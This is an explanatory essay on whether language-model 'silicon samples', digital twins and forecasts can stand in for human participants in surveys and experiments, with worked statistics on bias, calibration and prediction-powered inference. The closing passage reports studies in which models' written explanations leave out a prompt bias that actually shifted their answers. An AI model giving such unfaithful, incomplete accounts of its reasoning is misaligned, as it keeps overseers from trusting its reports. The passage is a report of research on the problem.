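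In an earlier version of the study, *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), GPT-4 reproduced 76.0% of 618 main effects and produced significant results for 71.6% of the effects that were null in humans. These rates are so close that a significant simulated result is almost uninformative. If half of a researcher's hypotheses are true, a hypothesis that GPT-4 "confirms" has a 0.76/(0.76 + 0.716), or about 51%, chance of being true. This estimate may be slightly low, since some of the original null results may have missed real effects.

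GPT-4 reproduced only 47.0% of 138 interaction effects, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a discount might attract new customers but not loyal ones. Companies often want to know about such interactions so they can decide which customers to offer a discount.

Too little variation in models' answers may cause many of the false positives. A significance test compares the difference between two groups with the variation within them, so a trivial difference can look reliable when that variation is too small. Suppose a treatment changes answers by 0.05 human standard deviations in an experiment with 200 participants per group. Among people, the difference is 0.5 standard errors, well below the roughly 2 needed for significance. If a model's answers change by the same amount but have only 24% of the human standard deviation, the figure for silicon samples on the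 World Values Survey, the difference is about 2.1 standard errors and counts as significant. False positives may also arise because models process every word of a treatment, while people skim.

Some of the validation studies that Hullman and colleagues reviewed check only the direction and significance of effects, and Cui and colleagues' results are a good reason not to rely on that. For the 156 comparisons from the *Nature* archive, GPT-4's predictions matched the human studies on significance in 91 or 110 cases, depending on how Shao and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of the predictions. Predicting that every effect was non-significant would have matched the human studies in 93 cases.

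### What else changes when the price changes

A randomised experiment changes one thing and keeps everything else the same on average, but changing one detail in a prompt also changes what the model infers about everything the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia made this argument in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), using the price of a product as their main example.

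A researcher can learn how many customers would buy a bottle of cola at $3 and at $4 by having a shop set the price at random. Customers' incomes and the prices of rival brands then don't depend on the price of the cola. But in the text that models learn from, a cola that costs $4 is more likely to be in an expensive shop, or in a year when every brand costs more. When the price in a prompt changes, the model may therefore also change the customer and the market it simulates.

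The argument can be written as a formula. Let u stand for the unstated circumstances, p(u | treatment) for the probability the model gives them after reading the treatment prompt, and y for the average answer in those circumstances. The simulated effect then equals

Σ p(u | control) × [y(treatment, u) − y(control, u)] + Σ [p(u | treatment) − p(u | control)] × y(treatment, u).

The first sum is the effect of the treatment with the circumstances held fixed, which is what an experimenter wants to measure. The second comes entirely from changes in what the model infers about those circumstances. With human participants, random assignment makes the second sum zero on average, but nothing makes it zero for a model.

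Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival brand costs $3, and that 60% of customers would buy the cola at $3 and 30% at $4. The true effect of the higher price is then −30 points. If the rival also cost $4, 55% would buy the cola at $4. Suppose also that the model's predictions are based on a $3 rival when the cola costs $3, but on an 80% chance of a $4 rival when the cola costs $4. It will predict that 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 30% = 50% of customers buy at $4, an effect of only −10 points. A shop that raised its price because of this prediction would lose half its buyers.

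A larger silicon sample would not help, because the model makes the same inference for every persona. Stating the rival's price in the prompt would remove this error, but Gui and Toubia warn that it also draws attention to the rival. The simulated customer may then weigh a price that real shoppers never look at. They prefer to tell the model the experiment's design, including that the price varies at random, and this improved the predictions of every model they tested. Experimenters usually hide the design from human participants because knowing it might change their behaviour. A model that knows the design could in principle start answering like a participant who had guessed the hypothesis.

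Detailed personas partly solve this problem. Shao and colleagues' personas included the same real answers in both conditions, which left less for the model to infer about the respondent. But such personas don't hold market conditions constant. The problem is probably smaller for the messages in Ashokkumar and colleagues' archive than for prices, because reading a paragraph about vaccines implies less about a person's circumstances than paying $4 for a cola.

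### Centaur and the claim to cover any experiment

The most ambitious attempt to simulate experiments is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on text transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Each transcript gave the instructions, then one person's choices and their outcomes in order. The model was trained to predict only the choices. It outperformed existing cognitive models, as Anthis and colleagues also note.

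Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language. To support this, they tested it on three experiments outside the training data. The first changed the story around a familiar task, the second added a third option to a task that had two, and the third covered logical reasoning, which was missing from the training data. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama model in all three.

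These tests mostly measure how well a model predicts a person's next choice when it is given their real earlier choices. That is easier than simulating a whole participant. If people repeat their last choice 80% of the time, a program that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time, even if it uses no information about the task. But if the program had to generate the choices itself, it would make the same one forever.

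Critics tested whether Centaur relies on patterns like this. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* (2025), Liu and Ding removed the task instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always give one particular answer. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It generally did best with the correct instructions, so they did have some effect on its predictions. In a memory test by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, Centaur recalled 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate whole sessions. Its behaviour diverged systematically from people's, even though it predicted single choices accurately.

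Binz and colleagues partly answer this last objection. They also ran Centaur on its own choices in a few tasks and reported that its results resembled people's, including in how much it explored unfamiliar options. Both sets of findings can be right if Centaur simulates some tasks well and others badly. But the digit test is hard to reconcile with the word "any", because a memory test is easy to put into words.

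Later results also support a narrower claim. In tests by Peng and colleagues, Centaur made worse digital twins than GPT-4.1. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, point out that models with about one billion parameters achieve much of the accuracy of large models trained on the same collections of experiments. They add that this accuracy comes from families of closely related studies, so it is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the results of a new intervention in a new population. The same caution applies to the Socrates models, which were trained on SocSci210.

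### Forecasting the effect directly

A model can also predict an experiment's results without simulating its participants. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists register before a study and asked for the size of each effect and an uncertainty range. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all about randomised trials. Each model answered only questions from papers released after its training data ended.

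On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, 47% lower than the 0.040 from always predicting zero. Its predicted effect sizes were also fairly well calibrated. When Astra's forecast was 0.10 standard deviations higher, the reported effect was about 0.086 higher on average. If its forecasts had been twice as large as the reported effects, the reported effect would have been only 0.05 higher. Astra's ranges contained the true result about as often as they should have, and they were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

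The improvement over GPT-4's simulated respondents has at least two possible causes. One is that Astra is a much newer model, though the older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.1 came close on the same 21 papers, with mean squared errors of 0.023 and 0.030. The other is the method, which may matter more. A model that forecasts an effect can use what researchers have written about how small such effects usually are, but that knowledge doesn't help a model answer a question as a persona. Testing one model with both methods on the same experiments would show how much the method matters.

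Direct forecasts do not simulate a population, so the argument from training text no longer supports them. That is no disadvantage to someone who only wants to know whether a programme will work. Vivalt raises the uncomfortable question for economists of what is gained from research that only modestly changes a model's earlier prediction.

### Groups and field experiments

People behave differently in a group discussion than when they answer a questionnaire alone. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated three foreign-policy experiments with individuals and groups. The simulated treatment effects went in the same direction as the human ones, but how closely they matched varied with the task and with how the groups took advice. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to decide which treatments are worth testing on people.

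Models can also be so good at a task that a treatment has little room to help them. Shao and colleagues simulated an experiment in which five people each hold different facts and have to pool them. An AI facilitator led human groups to mention 2.9 more of the 30 facts. Groups played by Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned 27.24 facts without a facilitator, so no treatment could have added more than 2.76, and the facilitator added 1.02. When another model, Mistral, played the groups, the facilitator appeared to reduce the number of facts by 1.79.

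Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life instead of what they say in a survey. Because these experiments are slow and expensive, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built an automated system to predict their results and applied it to 276 of them. Websites run a cheap kind of field experiment called an A/B test, which randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* compared model predictions with click rates from a public archive of headline tests and found that the raw predictions were biased as well as noisy.

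Batistoni and colleagues studied two field experiments on COVID vaccination, in rural Ghana and in Sweden, where official records showed who got vaccinated. They gave GPT-4o and four open-weight models a description of each participant and treatment, and asked for the probability that the person would get vaccinated. Some predicted vaccination rates were wrong by as much as 75 percentage points. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points among the participants set aside for testing. After fine-tuning on related trials and surveys, the four open-weight models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

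GPT-4o predicted 4.2 points without any fine-tuning. This is closer to the trial's published estimate than to the result for the test participants, so the model may have been reproducing the published estimate.

The researchers then fine-tuned the open-weight models on pilot data from a fifth of each trial's participants. The predicted vaccination rates became much more accurate, but the predicted effects mostly reproduced the pilot's chance errors. In the Swedish pilot, the payment had raised vaccination by only 1.6 points, and models trained on the pilot alone predicted between 1.6 and 2.8. Across all five Swedish treatments, these models had a typical error of 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 1.7 for using the pilot's results as the forecast and 2.3 for predicting no effect.

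These differences are all too small to show which method is best, because sampling error in the trial alone could produce an error of up to 3.5 points. But they show how a simulation can accurately predict the share of people who get vaccinated in every group without having learned what the treatment does. If 44% of a control group and 48% of a treatment group get vaccinated, a model that predicts 46% for both is within two points each time but predicts no treatment effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

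## When simulated answers count as evidence about people

Tests of simulation compare a model's answers with answers already collected from people. But a researcher who uses the model to save money has to rely on it where human answers are scarce or missing. Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this.

The heuristic approach treats model answers as interchangeable with human ones. Researchers show that a model matches people on some questions, then use the model alone on related questions. One group found that models reproduce human behaviour in trust games, in which a player hands over money that the other player may or may not return, and argued that models could therefore be used to study human trust more broadly. Other researchers cite realistic-looking text, or even the reasons a model gives for its answers, as evidence that it can stand in for people.

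In statistical calibration, researchers also ask some people the question they are studying, and use those answers to correct the model's. Hullman and colleagues consider the heuristic approach useful for exploring ideas but unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis, because a model that matches people's answers on one question may still be systematically wrong on the next.

### Two conditions for replacing people

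*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) sets out what a researcher must assume to use a model's answers without correction. It treats the model as a black box, so the assumptions don't depend on how any particular system works.

One condition is that there is no leakage, meaning that the model's training data doesn't include the material it is tested on. Instructing a model to ignore such material doesn't help much. GPT-4o completed 344 of 10,000 descriptions of congressional bills word for word, and still completed 330 when told to ignore anything after the bill's date.

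Researchers can avoid this condition if they can list every scenario of interest, such as all combinations of players and stakes in a game. They then have people play a random sample of them. The model's accuracy on that sample is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if the model has memorised part of the list.

The other condition is that the averages that define the estimate must stay the same when the model's answers replace people's. For example, the mean answer μ is the value that makes the average of Y − μ zero, where Y is a person's answer. A model gets the mean right if its errors average to zero over the whole population, but it gets the difference between two groups right only if its errors have the same average in both groups.

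Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with a regression of donations on political affiliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that supporters of party A donate $52 on average and supporters of party B donate $50. A model predicts $53 and $49. Both predictions are within about 2% of the true averages, and if the parties are the same size, the predicted overall average of $51 is exactly right. But the predicted gap between the parties is $4, twice the real gap.

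In general, if Z is 1 for party A and 0 for party B, and ε is the model's error, the regression's estimate of the gap is off by Cov(Z, ε)/Var(Z). In the example, this is 0.5/0.25, or $2.

Adding personas makes the result more misleading. If donations have a standard deviation of $20, a survey of 200 people from each party has a margin of error of nearly $4, but its 95% confidence interval will contain the true gap about 95% of the time. Using 10,000 personas from each party gives a 95% confidence interval of about $3.45 to $4.55, which looks precise but excludes the true gap.

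Ludwig and colleagues prove that limiting the size of every error also limits the bias but doesn't remove it. A model could safely replace people in every possible analysis only if it made no errors. A researcher studying one gap between groups needs to know only that the errors don't differ between those groups. Checking this requires human answers, and a researcher who has enough of them has little need for the simulation.

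*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) shows that a regression can be badly misleading even when the labels it uses are highly accurate. Its example involves labelling documents, not simulating a survey. A researcher might have a model label posts as hate speech or not, then use a regression to relate the labels to the posters' characteristics. In the paper's artificial dataset, the labels were 90% accurate, but the regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

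The 40% is specific to that example and would be lower with more documents, because the intervals would shrink around the same wrong value. A 10% error rate can produce a large false difference between groups when the errors run in opposite directions. Suppose 20% of men's posts and 20% of women's posts contain hate speech, and a model mislabels 10% of each. If its mistakes are all false alarms for men and all misses for women, its labels put the rates at 30% and 10%, a 20-point difference that doesn't exist, even though the labels are 90% accurate for both groups.

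### Correcting a model with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human sample to correct a large set of model answers. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that, for averages, the basic version matches the older "difference estimator" from survey statistics.

The researcher needs N personas and a smaller sample of n people from the same population. The model answers as every persona. It also answers as each of the n people, based on the same kind of description. If f is the model's answer and Y is the person's, the corrected estimate is

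(mean of f over the N personas) + (mean of Y − f over the n people).

Suppose 60% of 10,000 personas approve of a policy. In a survey of 500 real people, 48% approve. The model predicted 57% for those same people, which is 9 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 9 = 51%.

The corrected estimate is 3 points above the human sample's result because the model predicted less approval for the 500 people than for the population (57% against 60%). This gap suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many of the kinds of people who disapprove.

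The method works because the model's average, E[f], cancels out. Over many samples, the first term averages E[f] and the second averages E[Y] − E[f], so their sum averages E[Y], the true human average, even if the model is heavily biased.

Song and colleagues also note that the method assumes the people and the personas represent the same population. If willingness to take part depends on the answer itself, the corrected estimate will be biased, as an ordinary survey would be. If the researcher fine-tunes the model on people's answers and then uses the same answers for the correction, the model's errors will look too small and the confidence intervals will be too narrow.

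Correcting simulated answers for the whole population doesn't correct them for each group. An average error of 9 points could be 1 point in one group and 17 in another, so an estimate for a small minority still requires real answers from enough people in that minority.

### How many respondents the model's answers are worth

The basic correction can make an estimate less precise than one based on the human sample alone. Suppose the model's answers vary as much as people's and correlate with them at 0.2. If σ² is the variance of people's answers, then the variance of Y − f, the difference between a person's answer and the model's, is σ² + σ² − 2 × 0.2σ² = 1.6σ². The researcher would then need 60% more people to match the precision of using human answers alone.

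A weight solves this problem. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the estimate

Ȳ + λ × (f̄_N − f̄_n),

where Ȳ is the mean human answer, and f̄_N and f̄_n are the model's mean answers for the personas and for the people in the sample. Setting λ to 1 gives the basic correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. If model answers are unlimited, f̄_N has no sampling error and the variance of the estimate is

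[σ_Y² − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ²σ_f²]/n.

This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, f)/σ_f². Substituting that value gives

σ_Y² × (1 − r²)/n,

where r is the correlation across people between their answers and the model's. An ordinary survey has a variance of σ_Y²/n, so n people plus the model are worth n/(1 − r²) people alone.

| Correlation between people's answers and the model's | What 1,000 respondents are worth with the model's help |
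|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,042 |
| 0.35 | 1,140 |
| 0.5 | 1,333 |
| 0.8 | 2,778 |

A correlation of 0.2, about the average for Peng and colleagues' digital twins, is therefore equivalent to having only about 4% more respondents. If each respondent costs $5, that saves about $200 on a survey of 1,000. A correlation of 0.8 would be equivalent to having 2.8 times as many respondents.

The model's average error has no effect on this gain. A model that is 30 points too high for everyone is as useful as an unbiased one with the same correlation. A model that gives every persona the same answer adds nothing, even if it gets the topline exactly right, because f̄_N and f̄_n are then equal. Drawing the model's answers at random makes their variety more realistic but adds noise that lowers r, so for this purpose a persona's stated probability of saying "yes" is better than a simulated "yes" or "no".

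The human sample can't be tiny. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the weighted correction beats the human sample alone only if the correlation r is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of people in the sample. With 27 people or fewer, a correlation of 0.2 is too low for the correction to help.

Bang and colleagues offer another way to combine simulated and real answers. They express a model's worth as a number of respondents, which can be added to the number of real respondents if the researcher weights both sources optimally. A model worth 23 respondents makes a poll of 100 as precise as one of 123, but it barely improves a poll of 1,000. This calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on the new question as it was on earlier ones. Prediction-powered inference avoids that assumption by measuring the model's errors on the new question.

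### What researchers have gained so far

In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) applied this kind of correction to studies that combine people with language models. They treat people's answers as the gold standard and the model's answers as "potentially informative observations". In their main application, as Hullman and colleagues describe it, they added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another team gained up to 14% on two large surveys.

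Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the method on 83 questions from the General Social Survey and a national health survey. They took the large set of descriptions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs. Conventional statistical models trained on survey answers improved estimates of averages as much as surveying 7% to 12% more people would have. Language models also improved the estimates, but by less. Gains were generally larger for health than for opinions, probably in part because the American Community Survey doesn't ask about politics.

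The gain also depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. Wei and Zhu found smaller gains for regression coefficients than for averages, so a model that helps estimate how many people support a policy may not help estimate how support changes with education.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a much larger gain. In the best setting of one case study, the model's predictions improved precision about as much as recruiting nearly 50% more participants. By the formula above, a gain that size would require a correlation of about 0.58.

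Hullman and colleagues doubt that better models alone will make such gains common, because people often give different answers to the same question at different times, and their view on one issue may not predict their view on another. They also ask whether researchers with enough human answers to measure the model's errors reliably would be just as satisfied with those answers alone. For a small survey, they may well be. The extra work makes more sense for an expensive study where a few per cent matters, such as a large health trial.

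Experiments can also benefit from a model's ability to answer as the same persona with and without the treatment. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, derive several corrected estimates of treatment effects that are unbiased even in small samples. Their software guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, shows how to divide a budget of $5,000 if a person costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. Spending everything on 1,000 people gives a standard error of 0.0595. The best mix, 970 people and 7,500 personas, lowers it to 0.0431, which would take about 1,900 people without the personas.

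That example is very favourable to the model. Van Loon and Kanopka generated the "predictions" by adding random noise to the true answers, so the two correlated at roughly 0.77 under treatment and 0.64 without it. Digital twins have rarely achieved correlations close to these.

### Choosing the result by choosing the prompt

A researcher with no human answers for comparison can keep trying different models and prompts until they get a result they like. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much freedom researchers have to do this. He used data from 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on their feelings towards Black and white Americans. He simulated all 85 people in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature or reasoning setting, the amount of demographic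 information, and whether the questions came one at a time or together.

The two scores had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people, but it ranged from −0.26 to 0.71 among the simulated ones, depending on the setup. The most accurate setup, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 changed it to 0.00, though a researcher could easily defend any of these settings in a methods section.

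Chance explains some of the spread. With samples of 85, correlations from this many runs would probably span about 0.6 even if every setup were identical, but the actual range was almost 1.

There was also no best setup to recommend, because setups that reproduced the distribution of answers to one questionnaire well were not significantly better at reproducing the other. The average correlation across all setups was 0.21, close to the human figure, but Cummins tested only one pair of questionnaires, so the match may be luck.

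Ludwig and colleagues found the same problem when they had five models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts for each model. The estimated relation between the labels and later share returns varied in size and even in direction across these combinations.

Human answers remove most of this freedom, because once a researcher uses them to correct the estimates, every setup estimates the same quantity. A poor prompt then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Ludwig and colleagues tested this on samples of 5,000 congressional bills, of which only 250 had human labels. The corrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, whichever model and prompt they used. The corrected estimates were also more accurate on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Someone could still try many prompts and report the most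 convenient corrected estimate, but the choice would change the result much less.

For studies without a correction, Cummins recommends registering the setup in advance, along with any setups the researcher tried and rejected. He also suggests publishing a specification curve, a chart of the results from every reasonable setup. The chart would show if a result depends on one temperature setting. It can't identify the right setup, and all the setups may share the same error.

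### Uses that can tolerate errors

A simulation needs weaker guarantees if its results only help decide what to ask people next, because the later human study can catch the model's mistakes. Hullman and colleagues describe this as simulating first and validating afterwards. A researcher might use a model to find a confusing instruction, test the branching of a questionnaire, choose among several versions of a treatment or decide which published findings most need replication.

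Stanford University lists estimating sample sizes among the uses of simulation. This use is risky because if a model predicts twice the real effect, the study will have only a quarter of the participants it needs.

Simulation can also be a poor filter for hypotheses. In Cui, Li and Zhou's tests, GPT-4 produced significant results almost as often when people showed no effect as when they showed one. At those rates, if 10% of a researcher's hypotheses are true, 10.5% of those that pass the simulation will be true. Ranking treatments by their predicted effects is more promising, since GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with real effects in Ashokkumar and colleagues' survey experiments. Hullman and colleagues expect such rankings to be coarser than they look, and suggest that laboratories publish them alongside the eventual human results so that others can see how coarse they are.

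False negatives are harder to notice than false positives. If a model predicts no effect for an idea that would have worked, the researcher drops it and no human study reveals the error. Over time, this could push a field towards questions that models answer well. Hullman and colleagues expect those questions to involve tightly specified surveys and written messages, rather than situations that depend on tone of voice or gesture.

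### Speaking for people nobody asked

Cummins warns that simulating vulnerable or hard-to-reach groups may create an illusion of representation while speaking over those people. The worry is partly about accuracy, because if researchers can't find a reliable setup for people who are well represented in the training text, they have even less reason to trust one for people who are not.

Replacing a survey with a simulation would be objectionable even if the simulation were accurate. A survey is one of the few ways people without power can tell a government or company what they think. They can also refuse to answer, object to the question or raise something the researcher hadn't considered. A city that only simulates its tenants' answers before changing their housing rules hasn't consulted them, even if it predicts those answers correctly.

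Hullman and colleagues note that supporters of simulation hope to use it for small minorities and other groups that are hard to survey. One argument for this is that nobody is consulting many of these people now. A rough estimate might persuade an agency that a problem deserves a proper study. But the agency could also use the estimate as an excuse not to pay for one, particularly since estimates are hardest to check for these groups.

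The objection is also weaker for some studies. Few people would feel silenced if a company tested a yoghurt label on personas instead of on them. Other experiments could harm their participants, as the Stanford prison experiment did in 1971, when students played guards and prisoners. Simulating a harsher version would spare people that harm, but nobody could check the result without running the experiment on people.

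Statistical calibration answers part of the objection because it keeps real people in the study. At a correlation of 0.2, a researcher who wants the precision of 1,000 respondents still has to ask 960. Much better models, with a correlation of 0.8, would reduce that number to 360, and fewer people would have the chance to say something unexpected.

Digital twins also raise a question of consent. Someone taking a survey can skip a question or leave, but their twin will answer whatever a client asks, including questions the person would have refused. The person may never find out. Agreeing to an interview about one's life doesn't obviously mean agreeing to this use of it. Companies could let people choose which subjects their twins may be asked about, and delete the twins on request.

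## What a simulated reason explains

Researchers can check a simulated answer by putting the same question to people. Many also ask the persona why it gave its answer. The reason the model writes, called a rationale, is harder to check because it can be evidence of several things.

The Trust Game is a standard experiment in economics. One player, the trustor, receives $10 and chooses how much to send to a second player. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to return. Suppose a persona described as a 45-year-old nurse sends $7 and says she did so because most people are fair. A researcher might draw any of three conclusions.

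| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| What people say: nurses like her would give this reason. | Ask real players for their reasons and compare. |
| Why people act: nurses like her send money because they think others are fair. | Change what real players believe about the other player and see whether they send less. |
| Why the model answered: the belief led the model to answer $7. | Change the belief in the model's text and see whether the answer changes. |

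Each claim can be true while the others are false. Real nurses might sincerely talk about fairness but send money because an experimenter is watching. A model that had learned from their explanations would accurately reproduce what nurses say but misidentify why they send money. The model might also have answered $7 because published Trust Game results contain many similar figures, regardless of what it wrote about fairness.

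Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, warns that a system can predict people's choices from correlations and then add a persuasive explanation. Such a system would score well on accuracy and plausibility without identifying why people made those choices.

### The case for asking personas why

Simulated rationales are easy to generate, and they can suggest explanations that a researcher hadn't considered. In *Theorizing with Large Language Models*, Tranchero, Brenninkmeijer and colleagues simulated people exploring options under uncertainty and asked the simulated agents to explain their decisions. The researchers could also change an agent's role, preferences or abilities directly, which is seldom possible with people. Hullman and colleagues quote the paper's view that the search for mechanisms is "greatly aided by the ability to prompt AI agents to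 justify strategic choices".

Other researchers analyse rationales much as they would interviews. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), two researchers read a sample of rationales to understand why the agents responded as they did. They then counted phrases that suggested a pattern of reasoning, such as mentions of practical constraints.

In the best-known example, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), Xie, Chen and colleagues had models play the Trust Game as 53 personas. Each persona wrote out a belief, a desire and an intention before naming an amount to send. The researchers wanted these reasons because an agent could send a positive amount at random, which wouldn't be trust. One persona wrote of a strong belief in the goodness of humanity and sent all $10. Another, an analyst, noted that he knew nothing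 about the other player and sent $5. Xie and colleagues concluded that the reasons make sense of the amounts, and that GPT-4 can simulate people's trusting behaviour and the reasoning behind it.

The amounts seem to follow from the reasons, as we should expect from a text predictor that writes the amount last, since people rarely write in praise of the goodness of humanity and then offer nothing. The examples are good evidence that the model doesn't give at random, but weaker evidence about human reasoning, because the comparison with people is based on what players in earlier studies did with their money.

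A more cautious approach is to treat the rationale as a hypothesis. According to Hullman and colleagues, Centaur's developers took a strategy described by a language model, built a separate cognitive model that followed it, and measured how well that model predicted people's choices. The test doesn't depend on whether the language model used the strategy itself.

### Do people give the same reasons?

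In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) compared simulated reasons with real ones. They showed 94 Indian women three ideas for a sunscreen and asked how likely they were to buy each one, and why. They then used language models to sort the explanations into seven kinds of reason, such as price or trust in the evidence, and to mark whether each reason counted for or against buying.

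A statistical model predicted the women's ratings from their background, their sunscreen habits and the product, with an average error of 0.86 points on a five-point scale. Adding the women's reasons cut the error to 0.63 points.

The researchers then gave a language model the same background information, but not each woman's explanation or rating, and had it predict her reasons. The table shows the average error on 30 difficult cases.

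| Reasons given to the statistical model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Another woman's, chosen at random | 1.85 |
| Simulated | 2.28 |

The simulated reasons were worse than no reasons. They often repeated the product's selling points. For example, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, while a simulated reason for buying the product might be that its ingredients were natural. The language model listed roughly three times as many reasons as the women had given. It found about 63% of theirs, but only 21% of the reasons it listed were correct.

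This was a small study by two company employees, and the 30 cases were chosen for their difficulty. But it shows why the reason matters even when the predicted rating is right. A company would lower the price for a customer who finds the sunscreen too expensive, but publish more test results for one who doubts that it works.

The women's own reasons are also weaker evidence about why they act than the drop in error suggests. They wrote their explanations after giving their ratings, so some may have been justifying a number they had already chosen. Such explanations would help predict the rating even if the reasons in them had not influenced it.

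### Testing whether the belief mattered

A researcher can test whether the nurse's belief influenced the model's answer by changing the prompt and comparing the amounts. Each version needs many draws. If the amounts have a standard deviation of $2, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about $0.28 with 100 draws of each version.

| Change | What to expect if the belief matters |
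|---|---|
| Replace the written belief with "most people keep whatever they get" and let the model continue from there. | The gift falls. |
| Replace it with an equally long sentence about the weather. | The gift moves towards what the persona sends when no belief is stated. |
| Tell the persona that the other player can't return anything. | The gift falls, because the other player's fairness no longer affects what she gets back. |
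| Tell her that a computer always returns half. | Personas with and without the belief send similar amounts. |
| Ask for the amount first and the reason afterwards. | The average gift changes, if writing the belief down was what mattered. |

If the model writes the reason after the amount, the written reason can't have caused the amount. The same internal process might have produced both, but testing this would require changing the model's internal state rather than its text.

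Replacing the nurse's belief with the belief that people keep whatever they get may also lead the model to portray the nurse as poorer, less generous or more often cheated. Changing the price of cola raised the same problem. A smaller gift would show that the new sentence had influenced the answer, but not that it did so by lowering the expected return.

Xie and colleagues ran one of these tests with the Dictator Game, in which the first player can still send money but the second can't return any. In the human study they used for comparison, people sent an average of $6.00 in the Trust Game and $3.60 in the Dictator Game, a fall of 40%. GPT-4's average fell from $6.90 to $6.30, or about 9%.

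Xie and colleagues count this as human-like anticipation of a return, since the change is in the right direction and statistically significant, though only just. But the possibility of a return apparently accounted for only about $0.60 of GPT-4's gift. Its rationales changed more noticeably. In the Trust Game, one persona wrote of "putting faith in people", while in the Dictator Game another wrote about fairness and human kindness. A researcher who read only the rationales would conclude that GPT-4 distinguished between the games much more sharply than it did in its gifts.

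This weak response to incentives may be common. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard models cooperate too much in economic games and react too little to what they stand to gain.

Another of Xie and colleagues' tests had the opposite result. 54% of people were willing to rely on another person, but only 29% on a gamble with the same odds. For GPT-4 the figures were 72% and 21%, a difference in the same direction but about twice as large.

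In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested beliefs more directly. They asked three models how traits such as age or political views affect the amount people send in the Trust Game, then had the models play the game as 50 personas. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated amounts followed the order the model had stated, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated to it.

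| Beliefs added to the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The model's own, slightly altered | 0.30 | −0.14 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the correlation is with the altered beliefs. Reminding the two Llama models of their own beliefs made their gifts more consistent with them, so the reminder had some influence. But when the researchers changed the order slightly, the gifts mostly did not follow the new order. These models seem to act on a stated belief mainly when it agrees with what they would have done anyway. The numbers are rough, because each is a median over a few traits, and a trait with two values can score only 1 or −1. The models are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

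A simpler test is to delete part of the persona. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,000 personas. For each question, it removes the three traits that best explained a model's answers, or marks them "not recorded". It also collects new answers with the complete personas in the same run, so that ordinary variation between runs isn't mistaken for an effect of the missing traits. If a persona gave her religion as her reason, and her answers stayed the same after her religion was removed, that reason would be hard to believe.

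### What models leave out of their explanations

Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reflects what produced the model's answer. Most research on it concerns chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out steps before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two early approaches, both from 2023. Turpin and colleagues added a bias to the prompt, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations didn't mention the bias. Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. The effect on the final answer varied substantially between tasks.

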